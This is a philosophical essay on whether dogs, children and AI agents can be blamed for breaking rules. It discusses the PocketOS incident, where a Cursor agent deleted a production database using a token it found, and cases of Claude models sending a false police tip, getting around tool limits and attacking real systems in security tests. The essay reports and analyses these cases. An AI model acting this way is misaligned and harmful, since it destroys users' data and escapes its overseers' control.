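Young children are about as bad as dogs at obeying a rule when left alone. When Michael Lewis and colleagues told three-year-olds in a 1989 experiment not to peek at a toy, most of them peeked once the adult had left the room, and many of those then denied it or wouldn't answer. The children who denied it may have recognised that they had broken a rule, but as with the dogs, a simpler explanation is that they had learned that admitting things leads to trouble.

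The father can ask the child whether it would have been all right to take a biscuit if nobody was looking, or if Granny had said yes, or to take a cake instead. The answers won't be perfectly reliable, but they distinguish between possible rules that might take weeks of filming to tell apart in a dog. By the age of eight, a child can usually also say what the rule is for. It is therefore much easier to show that a child has access to a rule than that a dog does, even when the two behave the same way.

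Young children and dogs are more alike in their ability to follow a rule. A three-year-old who has left the biscuits alone on many afternoons, with nobody in the room, has shown as much of this ability as the dog in the kitchen. Under the principle, if the child then takes a biscuit, the child is just as culpable as an adult guest who heard the same instruction and ate one anyway. Few parents would agree. They might tell the child off, but they would think worse of the guest.

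One explanation is that telling children off helps them become responsible. Strawson described parents' treatment of young children as a compromise that shifts over time from managing them towards holding them to account. Delon argues that this purpose gives us reasons to judge children's motives, and that these reasons don't apply to animals, since a dog will never become a full member of the moral community. Simoneau-Gilbert similarly contrasts training with moral education. An owner can train a dog to respond to people's feelings, but a parent can also explain to a child why something is wrong, and expects the child eventually to judge its own feelings in light of those reasons.

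These are good reasons to treat a child differently from a dog, but they don't make the child any more at fault today. If the three-year-old is more to blame than the dog, it must be because of something the child already understands. How much a child understands varies a great deal with the rule. Simoneau-Gilbert cites the philosopher Paul Shapiro's example of a four-year-old who could be responsible for hitting his sister, but not for loudly pointing out a disabled stranger, because he couldn't be expected to see why that might be hurtful. Even with hitting, understanding comes in stages. In one study, children between three and nine tended to see harming members of another group as more like breaking a convention than a moral rule.

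A four-year-old who hits a child from another group may therefore know the rule against hitting, have followed it all week, and still not fully understand why it applies to that child too. Under the principle, the four-year-old either had access to the rule or didn't, so this partial understanding can't reduce the blame.

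## Software that breaks its instructions

Suppose the company with the old files had used an ordinary script instead of a language-model agent. The script deletes every file that nobody has opened for a year. The programmer wrote a comment in English saying that the script must never delete customer records, but forgot to write code that checks for them. The script runs overnight and deletes the records.

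Comments are notes for programmers, and the computer ignores them, so the script had no access to the rule and nobody would say it disobeyed. If the programmer had written a line of code that skips the customer folder, the script would have skipped it every time unless the hardware failed, and then it would have been unable to follow the rule. If the programmer had got that line wrong, the script would have run it as written. So when an ordinary program breaks a rule, it either has no access to the rule or is unable to follow it, and it isn't culpable under the principle.

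Engineers call such a failure a defect, a difference between what a program does and what its specification requires. People write the specification, as one would expect from Kripke's argument about machines. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) says people trust traditional systems because of evidence, such as tests and mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. Some safety-critical systems must fail no more than about once in 100 million hours (more than 11,000 years). Sifakis thinks AI components can't guarantee this by themselves, because they learn from data and their behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers rather than explicit rules.

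### Instructions that an agent can read

A language-model agent does read the comment. The instruction about customer records enters the agent's context window, the text it is working from, along with the user's request, file contents and any error messages. The model works out what to do next from all of this text, so the instruction influences what the agent does but doesn't guarantee compliance. Unlike the script, an agent can restate an instruction, apply it to a case its author never mentioned and comply on nearly every job, and still occasionally do what the instruction forbids.

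The agent is also an ordinary program at a lower level. Its code does the same kind of arithmetic whether the agent keeps the records or deletes them, and that code may contain no errors.

People sometimes describe the same event as both a defect and a violation. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, mentions a 2025 case involving Cursor, a tool whose AI agents write and edit code. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. A Cursor team member called this a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. "Bug" fits Plan Mode, which should have blocked the commands whatever the model produced, but it less obviously fits an agent that acknowledges an instruction and then acts against it.

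### The PocketOS deletion

Crane founded PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the company's main database. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. Crane's post is the fullest first-hand account, although he wrote it in the middle of the crisis and as a complaint against two suppliers. According to him, this is what happened:

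1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for trying things out, when it found that some login credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.
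4. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
5. The volume contained live customer data. It also contained the backups, because Railway kept them in the same place.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Priebe (2026) reports in *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* that the company eventually recovered its data, after an outage of more than 30 hours.

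Crane says the agent was working under Cursor's safety rules as well as his project's own. We know two of these rules because the agent quoted them afterwards. One, which included an expletive, was never to guess. The other was never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Git is a program that developers use to track changes to their code.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not checked whether the volume was shared with other environments or read Railway's documentation. It added that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

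### Do the premises hold?

Whether the agent broke a rule is less clear than its confession suggests. Deleting a Railway volume doesn't involve git, so the agent didn't break the git rule as written. The confession applies the rule anyway, on the grounds that deleting a database is far worse than anything the rule mentions. That is a sensible view of what the rule is for, like that of a teacher who counts the pupils in both minibuses. But on that view, the agent broke a wider rule against doing irreversible damage without permission, which the quoted instruction doesn't state. A human contractor would be expected to know that rule anyway, as the supply teacher was expected to check for missing children.

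The rule against guessing fits the case better, though it also needs interpretation. Nobody can check every assumption, so an agent couldn't follow the rule literally. A more reasonable reading is that the agent shouldn't rely on an unchecked assumption when being wrong would do serious harm. If the confession is accurate, the agent broke the rule in this sense.

Both rules were apparently in the text the agent was working from, and Crane says the quotations are consistent with Cursor's published wording and his own project rules. The agent's access to the facts is more doubtful. It seems not to have known that the volume held live data, and even Crane didn't know what the token could do. But Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and an agent about to delete something permanently has good reason to check the documentation. This agent could easily have done so, which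 makes its ignorance a weak excuse.

The ability premise has the least support. Crane doesn't describe earlier jobs on which the agent met a similar obstacle and stopped to ask. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of some of Anthropic's test results, reports that Opus 4.6 behaved destructively in 40–48% of coding tests under "prefill" conditions. Prefilling generally means that testers write the start of the model's output, which can steer the model towards bad behaviour. The model still avoided destructive behaviour in more than half of these tests, so it is plausible that the agent could have left the volume alone, but this doesn't show that it could do so when faced with mismatched credentials and a usable token.

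Even if all of this is settled against the agent, the conclusion still depends on the wide reading of the makeup premise. Keshet would deny that the deletion could count as the agent's own act, and Semler would ask whether the agent had any moral concepts.

Priebe, a lawyer, thinks the agent's conduct is the wrong focus. He blames a series of human and technical failures, and says that AI agents have no judgement at all. Yet he also compares this agent to an unsupervised contractor who "made a judgment call it was not qualified to make". People would usually blame such a contractor at least partly, even if they also blamed whoever gave them access. If agents really have no judgement, the comparison is misleading.

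### What the confession proves

Crane treats the confession as the agent's testimony "on the record, in writing". The news item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them came from the chatbot.

When Crane asked his question, the agent presumably still had access to the text of the session, including its rules, the commands it had run and their results. A language model can use such a text to write a convincing explanation of an act, whether or not the explanation is correct. If Crane had given the same text to a fresh copy of the model and asked why it had deleted the volume, the copy would probably have written a similar confession, although it hadn't deleted anything. If so, we can learn little from the confession that isn't already in the session's text.

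Some of the agent's claims are easy to check against a log of its actions, which would show whether it opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environments used the volume. Its claim that it "guessed" is much harder to check, if guessing means considering whether the volume was shared and assuming that it wasn't. Perhaps it never considered the question, which would be negligence rather than recklessness.

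An accusation alone may also produce an admission. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) describes how GPT-3, an early language model, would say that 3 + 3 is 6 and then apologise for its mistake if the user insisted that the answer was 7. This false confession resembles the guilty look dogs give when scolded, whether or not they ate the treat. The later GPT-4 stuck to the right answer, so not every model confesses this readily. Investigators could test how far an agent's admissions depend on its conduct by sometimes accusing it of things it hadn't done.

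Fleig-Goldstein also discusses image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one. When users complained, the systems often apologised and produced a "corrected" picture with another elephant. An apology like this isn't evidence that the system can do better. He thinks the sincerity of an apology depends on a wider set of commitments, including a commitment to honesty, and that a system's actions are better evidence of those commitments than its words.

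The PocketOS confession shows that the model could quote the rules and see how they applied to a database deletion when someone asked. That counts towards access, but only as a general capacity. In discussing the parents who forgot their child in the bath, Greenberg similarly distinguished realising something when asked from having already believed it. Crane's question may likewise have prompted the agent to make a connection it hadn't made before the deletion.

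Text that a model writes while working is better evidence, because it could have influenced what the model did next. It may still be an incomplete or misleading account of how the model reached its decision.

### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude did things it wasn't supposed to do, some of them on real websites. Claude exploited a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that was restricted or cost money, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact.

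The police tip form is the most useful case for testing the principle, because Anthropic has said what the instructions were. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page didn't contain one.

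Claude didn't break any of these instructions, unless a false tip counts as "destructive". If it broke a rule, it was the unwritten rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. A person who broke that rule couldn't escape blame by pointing out that nobody had mentioned it. Claude could probably state the rule if asked, but it is less certain that Claude recognised that the rule applied here. Its job was to make up tasks, and it may have treated the form as another exercise.

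In the cases involving restricted data, the restriction was some evidence that Claude shouldn't have the data. Limits on a tool are more ambiguous, because an agent might take them for a prohibition or for a technical fault that a competent worker would get around.

### How often it happens

Repeated tests give a better indication than a single incident of how often an agent would do the same thing again. The UK's AI Security Institute asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

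Nine lapses in 43 runs is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs are treated as independent. At that rate, a tester who tried the model only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no lapses. The model stayed within scope in the other 34 runs, which suggests that it was able to do so. But the nine lapses might all have happened after the model got stuck, like the software agent's lapses when the disk was full. The model may also have gone beyond what the testers intended without breaking a rule they stated.

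Lapses seem to be far rarer in ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of another model, Mythos Preview, found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. In the prefilled coding tests, the same model behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases. These figures measure different things, but they show that a compliance rate means little without a description of the situations it covers.

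A change in the situation can matter even when it has nothing to do with the rule. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short, irrelevant passages before moral questions. A pleasant passage might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a bad smell. They tested GPT-4.1 and three much smaller models on questions that included 687 easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

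Passages about unpleasant smells generally made the models less likely to choose the moral option. On the easy questions, the largest effect was in a small Llama model, where the probability of the moral option fell by an average of 30 percentage points compared with having no passage. But no model did more than about 9 points worse with unpleasant passages than with neutral ones, so most of the Llama model's drop came from adding any text, rather than from the unpleasant smell.

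After reading an unpleasant passage, one small model, Gemma, was 48 points more likely to call other people's conduct wrong. When the models judged longer stories about personal conflicts, the passages still changed their verdicts, but not in a consistent direction.

These results come mainly from small models choosing between fixed answers, so they don't show how often a leading agent would break an instruction. But they make it harder to know which conditions a record of compliance covers. It may be necessary to test even reasonable assumptions, such as that an agent that leaves customer records alone will still do so after reading an email about a blocked drain. A model whose willingness to help an injured stranger depends on such things looks a little like McKenna's woman, whose willingness to help depends on a Yankees cap.

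Irrelevant things affect people's behavior too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. We don't usually excuse someone for ignoring an injured stranger because a lawnmower was running nearby. So being sensitive to irrelevant things can't be enough to excuse a model, unless the effect is strong enough to take away its ability to do the right thing.

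### Neglect, inability or a competing goal

The PocketOS deletion looks like neglect if we accept the agent's own account that it made an assumption without checking it. The elephant pictures look more like inability, because the systems kept failing after people pointed out the mistake and let them try again. In other cases, a model seems to have noticed that something might be wrong but carried on to finish its task.

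The best evidence of software breaking its instructions comes from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. This seems at first to be a good excuse, since someone on a film set who breaks a window because the director says it is made of sugar isn't to blame if it turns out to be glass.

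But Anthropic then edited one of the transcripts to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but still carried out attacks. That is closer to throwing the brick after beginning to suspect that the window is real.

Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that Anthropic used two labels for this behaviour. "Biased reasoning" means interpreting the evidence selectively in order to continue the task. A person who reasoned this way might resemble Garvey's social climbers, who failed to believe that their child was in danger because they were busy planning a party. "Recklessness" means being willing to cause harm in single-minded pursuit of the task. This is close to the word's legal meaning, and neither label describes simple forgetfulness.

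The same tests provide some evidence against inability. In one, a model stopped once the researchers clearly told it that it had no authorisation. Another model recognised the name of a real company, concluded that it might not be in a simulation, and treated the company as off limits. In recreated versions of the incidents, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to about 31–33% in two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. So this kind of task doesn't force a model to cause harm. The older model might still have been unable to stop unless explicitly told it had no authorisation, much as Mele's Fred could leave his house only to escape a fire.

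Anthropic also says that the models in the four incidents only tried to solve the exercises they were given, and that some of them tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. But the PocketOS agent hadn't been told to attack anything either, and it too seems to have put finishing the job ahead of avoiding damage. A competing goal doesn't excuse a person who could have put it aside. Teachers who leave without counting the pupils because they want the bus to be on time are more to blame than those who forget. Whether a competing goal excuses an agent depends partly on whether the instruction had any influence on it.

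### Fleig-Goldstein's test of commitment

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a way to find out. He argues that a system is accountable for violating a norm only if it has a commitment to that norm, and he gives four combinations:

| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Has a commitment to it | Moral agent, praiseworthy | Prima facie blameworthy, morally accountable |
| Has no commitment to it | Mere conformance, not praiseworthy | Incompetent system, not morally accountable |

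A teacher who cares about the pupils' safety and counts them deserves praise. If the teacher forgets one day, they are open to blame unless they have an excuse. A turnstile that counts every pupil correctly merely conforms, so it doesn't deserve praise, and one that gets the number wrong needs repair. Under the principle, by contrast, access to a rule and the ability to follow it are enough for culpability, with or without a commitment to the rule.

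Fleig-Goldstein thinks we can test whether a system has a commitment without knowing whether it is conscious or what it believes. His test is based on resource-rationality, which means doing as well as possible at a goal in a particular environment, given one's constraints. A constraint is any physical fact about a system that makes the goal harder to achieve, such as limited memory, hunger, or misleading text in a model's context window. If investigators add or remove a constraint, a committed system will change its strategy so that it still does as well as it can. Fleig-Goldstein calls this ability a meta-reflective capacity and argues that it is necessary and sufficient for having a commitment.

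The company could test the software agent's commitment to protecting customer records by taking away the tool it normally uses to identify them. A committed agent would find another way to identify the records, leave doubtful files alone or ask for help. An agent with only a habit might carry on deleting. The company could also make the job easier, for instance by supplying a complete list of the records, and see whether the agent used it. Changing the colour of the folder icons would prove nothing, because it would not make the job harder.

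Someone who eats meat only when starving is more committed to veganism than someone who eats it when starving or whenever a host offers it. But we can't necessarily rank someone who gives in only to hunger against someone who gives in only to politeness. For Fleig-Goldstein, one commitment is stronger than another only if the constraints that break it are some, but not all, of those that break the other.

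The test is also meant to separate a weak commitment from a rule with an exception. Two vegans might both eat meat on a desert island, one because she can't hold out even though she thinks it is wrong, and the other because she thinks veganism doesn't apply to people who are starving. Fleig-Goldstein says that more willpower would change the first vegan's behavior but not the second's. Similarly, if the software agent deletes customer records only when the disk is full, we could give it more time to reason and see whether the deletions stop. This might show whether it had learned the company's rule or a narrower one. The result could be hard to interpret, though, because the extra reasoning might change the agent's view of what the rule is, just as a documentary might persuade the second vegan that starvation is no exception.

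Fleig-Goldstein thinks GPT-4 showed a limited commitment to getting sums right when it resisted the false correction. In his view, current language models have some real commitments, although these are weak and unlike ours. A dog that resists a lot of temptation also has a commitment, even if rewards and punishments taught it to resist. He accepts that a sufficiently resourceful toaster could be committed to making toast. Such commitments don't make any of these systems a responsible agent, because responsibility requires a strong enough commitment to the relevant norms.

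What counts as strong enough depends on why the system fails. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes three kinds of constraint, mainly by whether the agent can reasonably do something about them. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. If the driver misses it because they are upset about work, the failure is forgivable but still blameworthy, and they deserve a ticket. Someone who repeatedly drives drunk has shown they aren't competent to drive, and should lose their licence.

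This scheme allows for excuses, which the principle leaves out. It also requires more than a record of compliance, because the agent must keep adjusting its behavior as the rule becomes harder or easier to follow. The machine that looks up every response in a table would pass an ordinary test of access and ability if its table were good enough. Fleig-Goldstein's test would at least expose it to conditions that the table's author might not have foreseen.

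The two approaches can lead to opposite verdicts in the PocketOS case. When the agent met an obstacle, it changed its strategy and searched for a token that would let it carry out its fix. This is some evidence that it was committed to finishing the job, but not that it was committed to avoiding damage. A single violation can't show that it lacked the second commitment, since committed agents also make mistakes. If further tests showed that it did, the agent would be an incompetent system on Fleig-Goldstein's view and wouldn't be accountable for the deletion. Under the principle, it would still be culpable as long as it could have understood and followed the rule.

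Fleig-Goldstein's approach has an awkward consequence when applied to people. A teacher who understands the head-count rule and could easily follow it, but has never cared about it, has no commitment to the rule and so seems to belong in the same category as the broken turnstile. Fleig-Goldstein accepts something close to this. He treats a persistent failure to adjust as a lack of capacity rather than a culpable refusal, though he thinks severe measures such as confinement may still be justified. Most people would say that not caring makes the teacher more blameworthy. The principle fits that judgment better, as does Greenberg's condition about quality of will.

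Someone can be committed to a norm without having good will. Fleig-Goldstein allows that a person who recycles only to win people's trust and then cheat them is still committed to recycling. Sifakis doubts that behaviour is enough to establish trustworthy agency, which he thinks requires intentional action and an understanding of the norms. Fleig-Goldstein would reply that his test is enough to show whatever mental states responsibility needs. He says that observing meta-reflection deductively entails a commitment, but this follows only if we already accept that meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment.

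### The model, the copy or the product

So far "the agent" has meant at least three things. One is the model, Claude Opus 4.6, a trained network that many customers use at the same time. Another is the running copy of it that worked on Crane's job. A third is the whole product: the model, Cursor's software and instructions, and the tools the model could use. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) names both Claude and Cursor. Crane called the incident a Cursor failure and a Railway failure, and left the question of the model's responsibility for another time.

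The choice between the copy and the model affects whether the premises hold. The running copy had the rules in its context window and sent the command. But if it was new to PocketOS that afternoon, it had no record of following those rules. The model has a record in the sense that other copies have left other people's databases alone. But the model as a whole never received Crane's project rules, and most of its copies had nothing to do with him. If the access premise is true only of the copy and the ability premise has been shown only for the model, we can't combine them without a further argument.

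All the copies start from the same network, so what other copies do is strong evidence of what this one could do, and better evidence than one teacher's record would be about another teacher. But it is evidence only about copies in similar conditions. A copy in Cursor, with Cursor's instructions and a powerful token within reach, may behave differently from one answering questions in a chat window. The most informative record would come from the same model in the same product, doing similar work.

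We could instead treat the product as the violator, since the product is what the company deployed. That fits the case of Plan Mode, in which a model ignored an instruction and ordinary code failed to stop it. But the product includes parts that can't read rules, so it seems more like the school than the teacher.

The running copy is the closest match to the teacher, because it read the rules and then did the damage. It is also the least able to learn. For Fleig-Goldstein, a failure is forgivable if the agent can reasonably be expected to improve on it, and a copy may not last beyond its session. It can be more careful for the rest of the job and perhaps leave a note for the next copy. The model changes only if Anthropic retrains it, and the product changes when someone alters its software or instructions. Priebe reports that Railway added a delay before deletions take effect after the PocketOS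 deletion, but reports no improvement in the copy, the model or the product.

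## Whether to blame the animal or machine, or the people behind it

A dog's owner comes home, finds the cheese gone and shouts at the dog. Whether the dog was at fault is a separate question from whether shouting at it does any good. Shouting might stop dogs from taking food even if no dog is ever at fault, and it might change nothing in a dog that is at fault.

The principle is only about fault. Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* whether blaming such systems does any good, and try to answer without first settling whether the systems can be at fault.

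### What blaming is good for

They limit their argument to systems that are agents in a minimal sense, which they take from the philosopher Christian List. Such a system has states that represent how things are and states that represent its goals, and it can act on both. Toddlers, psychopaths and many animals are also agents in this sense, so being one doesn't settle whether something can be at fault. By "blame" they mean a wide range of reactions, from open anger to calmly unfriending someone online. The argument goes like this:

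1. Blaming people has several valuable functions, meaning that it has good effects.
2. If blaming a new kind of thing would have enough of these effects, we have some reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh this one.
3. Blaming AI systems would have enough of them.
4. So we have some reason to blame AI systems.

Most of the paper defends the third premise, one function at a time. Altehenger and Menges set aside retribution, or making the guilty suffer as they deserve. They see no value in it, and they doubt that blame could harm today's AI systems, which plausibly feel no pain and have no obvious interests.

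A more promising function of blame is to change behaviour. A system could send people's complaints to a human supervisor, who would reprogram it if they were fair, or it could learn from them directly. Altehenger and Menges think this might work better than it does with people, because a system that had learned to behave better wouldn't give in to temptation or start blaming someone else. That seems too optimistic about language-model agents, which sometimes acknowledge an instruction and then break it. Blame also can't change behaviour unless it reaches whatever does the learning. When Crane reproached the agent that had deleted his company's database, his complaint reached only the running copy. If a developer later trained the model on such complaints, its behaviour might change, but a neutral report of what happened might work just as well.

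Likewise, an owner who scolds a dog for taking food may teach it only to wait until the owner leaves.

Blame can also start a conversation about what was wrong with an act. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current AI systems can fully take part in such a conversation, because the systems can't explain how they reached their decisions. But people still discuss the wrongs of slaveholders who died long ago, and learn from it. Pedestrians could similarly discuss a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over other people's safety. Blaming the car would also let them protest and show one another that they care about safety, whether or not the car understood.

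The last function comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone means revising one's relationship with them because of what they did. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens believes in taking the utmost care over the staff plan. If he became careless, his employer might trust him less and give the job to someone else. Altehenger and Menges imagine replacing Stevens with an AI system that, after working well for years, starts to neglect the staff plan to search the internet for bargains. The household would stop relying on it and order another. Altehenger and Menges think people manage their relationships with pets similarly, for example by wanting to play less with a pet that disobeys.

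This uses the word "blame" too broadly, since people also stop relying on a kettle that leaks. Altehenger and Menges could reply that the butler system, unlike a kettle, has priorities, and that they are the wrong ones. The argument about protest seems better, but it doesn't explain why people should direct their protest at the car. The slaveholders are dead, but they could once have understood the objections to what they did. If engineers ranked speed above safety, pedestrians could protest and start the same conversation by blaming the engineers, who can answer.

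Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, but they think it might be justified to blame an AI system that isn't blameworthy. Blaming an innocent person is unfair largely because it hurts them, and blame doesn't seem to hurt an AI system. A scolding can frighten a dog, so by this reasoning we need to be more careful about blaming dogs unfairly than about blaming software unfairly. Anyone who thinks language models might have feelings should be careful about both.

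### Three kinds of responsibility

Daniel Tigard takes a different approach in "Artificial Moral Responsibility", published in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* in 2021. He argues that there are several kinds of responsibility, so a machine might have one kind without the others. He draws on Gary Watson, who distinguished two kinds, and David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three:

- Attributability: the act expresses the agent's character or values, so we can judge the agent by it, for example as cruel or cowardly.
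- Answerability: the act reflects the agent's judgment, so it makes sense to ask why the agent did this and not something else.
- Accountability: others can fairly demand that the agent treat them with regard, and can hold it to account if it doesn't.

A dog that often attacks strangers may have a vicious character, so its attacks may be attributable to it. The dog isn't answerable for them, because nobody can ask it to defend its reasons or reconsider them. Whether it is accountable depends on whether it can be fair to make demands of an animal that barely understands them.

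The software agent seems more answerable, since it will give reasons whenever someone asks, but these may not be the reasons it acted on. Whether it has a character is less clear, although the habits that all copies of a model share may come close to one.

Tigard is more hopeful about accountability, because a machine that learns could change its behaviour in response to people's reactions. This is a rather limited kind of accountability, since a spam filter also adjusts when people mark messages as junk, and people don't think the filter has wronged them by letting a junk message through.

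These distinctions make the principle's conclusion less clear, because "culpable" could have any of these senses. Attributability in particular fits neglect poorly. A teacher who forgets the head count while bandaging a child's foot has not expressed bad values, so if the teacher is culpable, it must be in another sense.

### Responses that don't depend on fault

Much of what people do after a dog or a program breaks a rule looks like blame but doesn't require anyone to be at fault:

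| Response | With the dog | With the software agent | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Say "no" and take the plate away | Stop the job and restore the records | Something has gone wrong |
| Retraining | Practise leaving food while the owner is out of the room | Train the model on jobs where the disk is full | It may happen again, and the agent can learn |
| Removing from use | Keep the dog out of the kitchen | Take away the agent's access to the records | The risk is too high |
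| Blaming | Hold the theft against the dog | Hold the deletion against the agent | The agent was at fault |

A hospital may stop a surgeon from operating because their hands have begun to shake, without blaming them. It may also blame a surgeon for a careless mistake but let them keep operating, because the mistake is unlikely to happen again. So an owner can shut the dog out of the kitchen, and a company can withdraw a program, without deciding whether the principle is true.

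An observer can find it hard to tell correction from blame, since an owner may say "no" in the same tone whether correcting a dog for eating cheese or blaming it. One difference is that different facts would make each response a mistake. If the owner learns that a guest gave the dog the cheese, resentment no longer makes sense, but the dog may still need more practice at leaving food alone.

### Whom people blame

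Philosophers generally think it makes no sense to blame a robot, but in studies by Bertram Malle and colleagues, about 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart tested whether blame depends on what a robot can understand. They asked 347 Americans to read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis knows there is a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the local groundwater, and uses it anyway. In the simplest version, Jarvis has concepts such as potatoes and dollars but not pollution or human health. In the next, it has those concepts too, and can talk with people and guess what they are thinking. In the most sophisticated version, it also has something like emotions, having learned "distress" from having a low battery.

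Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two. Of those two, they blamed the one with quasi-emotions no more than the one without. This fits the principle quite well, because people seemed to care whether Jarvis could understand the risk, not whether it had anything like feelings. But the two simplest robots differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which differences mattered. Participants also thought using the fertiliser was about equally wrong in all three versions, so how much they blamed a robot evidently depended on more than how wrong they thought the act was.

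The second experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared robots with people and companies. Each of the 513 participants read one of twelve versions of the potato story. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knew or didn't know that the fertiliser polluted groundwater. The season was then either wet, which diluted the fertiliser so that nobody fell ill, or dry, and many people fell seriously ill.

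Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than any other factor. Participants thought the act equally wrong whoever did it. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less in most conditions. They attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the others. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wording, such as saying that the robot merely "had information", participants didn't prefer it for the robot.

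Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people want to find a human who will take responsibility. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the effect is weak. The difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't. Kneer and Stuart's other experiment, which used a similar story, found no significant effect of the outcome on blame for the robot.

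Neither experiment was about a forgetful robot. The closest evidence on neglect is a study by Sophie van der Woerdt and Pim Haselager, which Stuart and Kneer cite. Participants blamed a robot more if it seemed to fail through lack of effort than if it seemed to lack the ability. So people may apply something like the ability premise to machines.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies of how people divide responsibility between an AI system and the people around it. British and American participants read about someone losing money because an AI system or a person had hacked into bank accounts. They rated each party separately on scales from 0 to 100. The average blame scores from two of the studies were:

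| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack the accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack the accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack the accounts | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to hack the accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human decides to hack the accounts | 94 | 26 |

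Participants generally gave most of the blame to whoever chose the illegal method. But they gave a blame score of 87 to a human who hacked the accounts on an AI's instructions, and 47 to an AI that did the same on a human's instructions. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. If so, participants were responding to a difference in ability, which is compatible with the principle, rather than showing prejudice in favour of machines or against people.

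The human still scored about 50 after only asking the AI to make money, which is harder to explain. Participants may have thought they should have supervised the AI. The stories also told participants what the AI had decided, which investigators in a real case are often trying to find out.

### Does blaming the machine let its makers off?

A company that sells a dangerous product has an obvious reason to encourage people to blame the product. Kneer and Stuart's experiment somewhat supports the worry that this would work. Participants thought the farming company had acted less wrongly when it used one of the more sophisticated robots. They also blamed the company slightly less, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), so it is weaker evidence than Kneer and Stuart's conclusion suggests.

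Carro and Lagnado found a different pattern when they added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer discovered before release that the AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another, the developer skipped the security tests. Participants held the developer strongly responsible for the losses in both versions. Mentioning the developer hardly changed their view of the AI, but it made them judge the user less harshly, especially when the user had only asked for money.

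Describing the machine differently also changed how much people blamed the user. In the last study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. A company might therefore protect its customers, and perhaps itself, just by describing its product as separate components.

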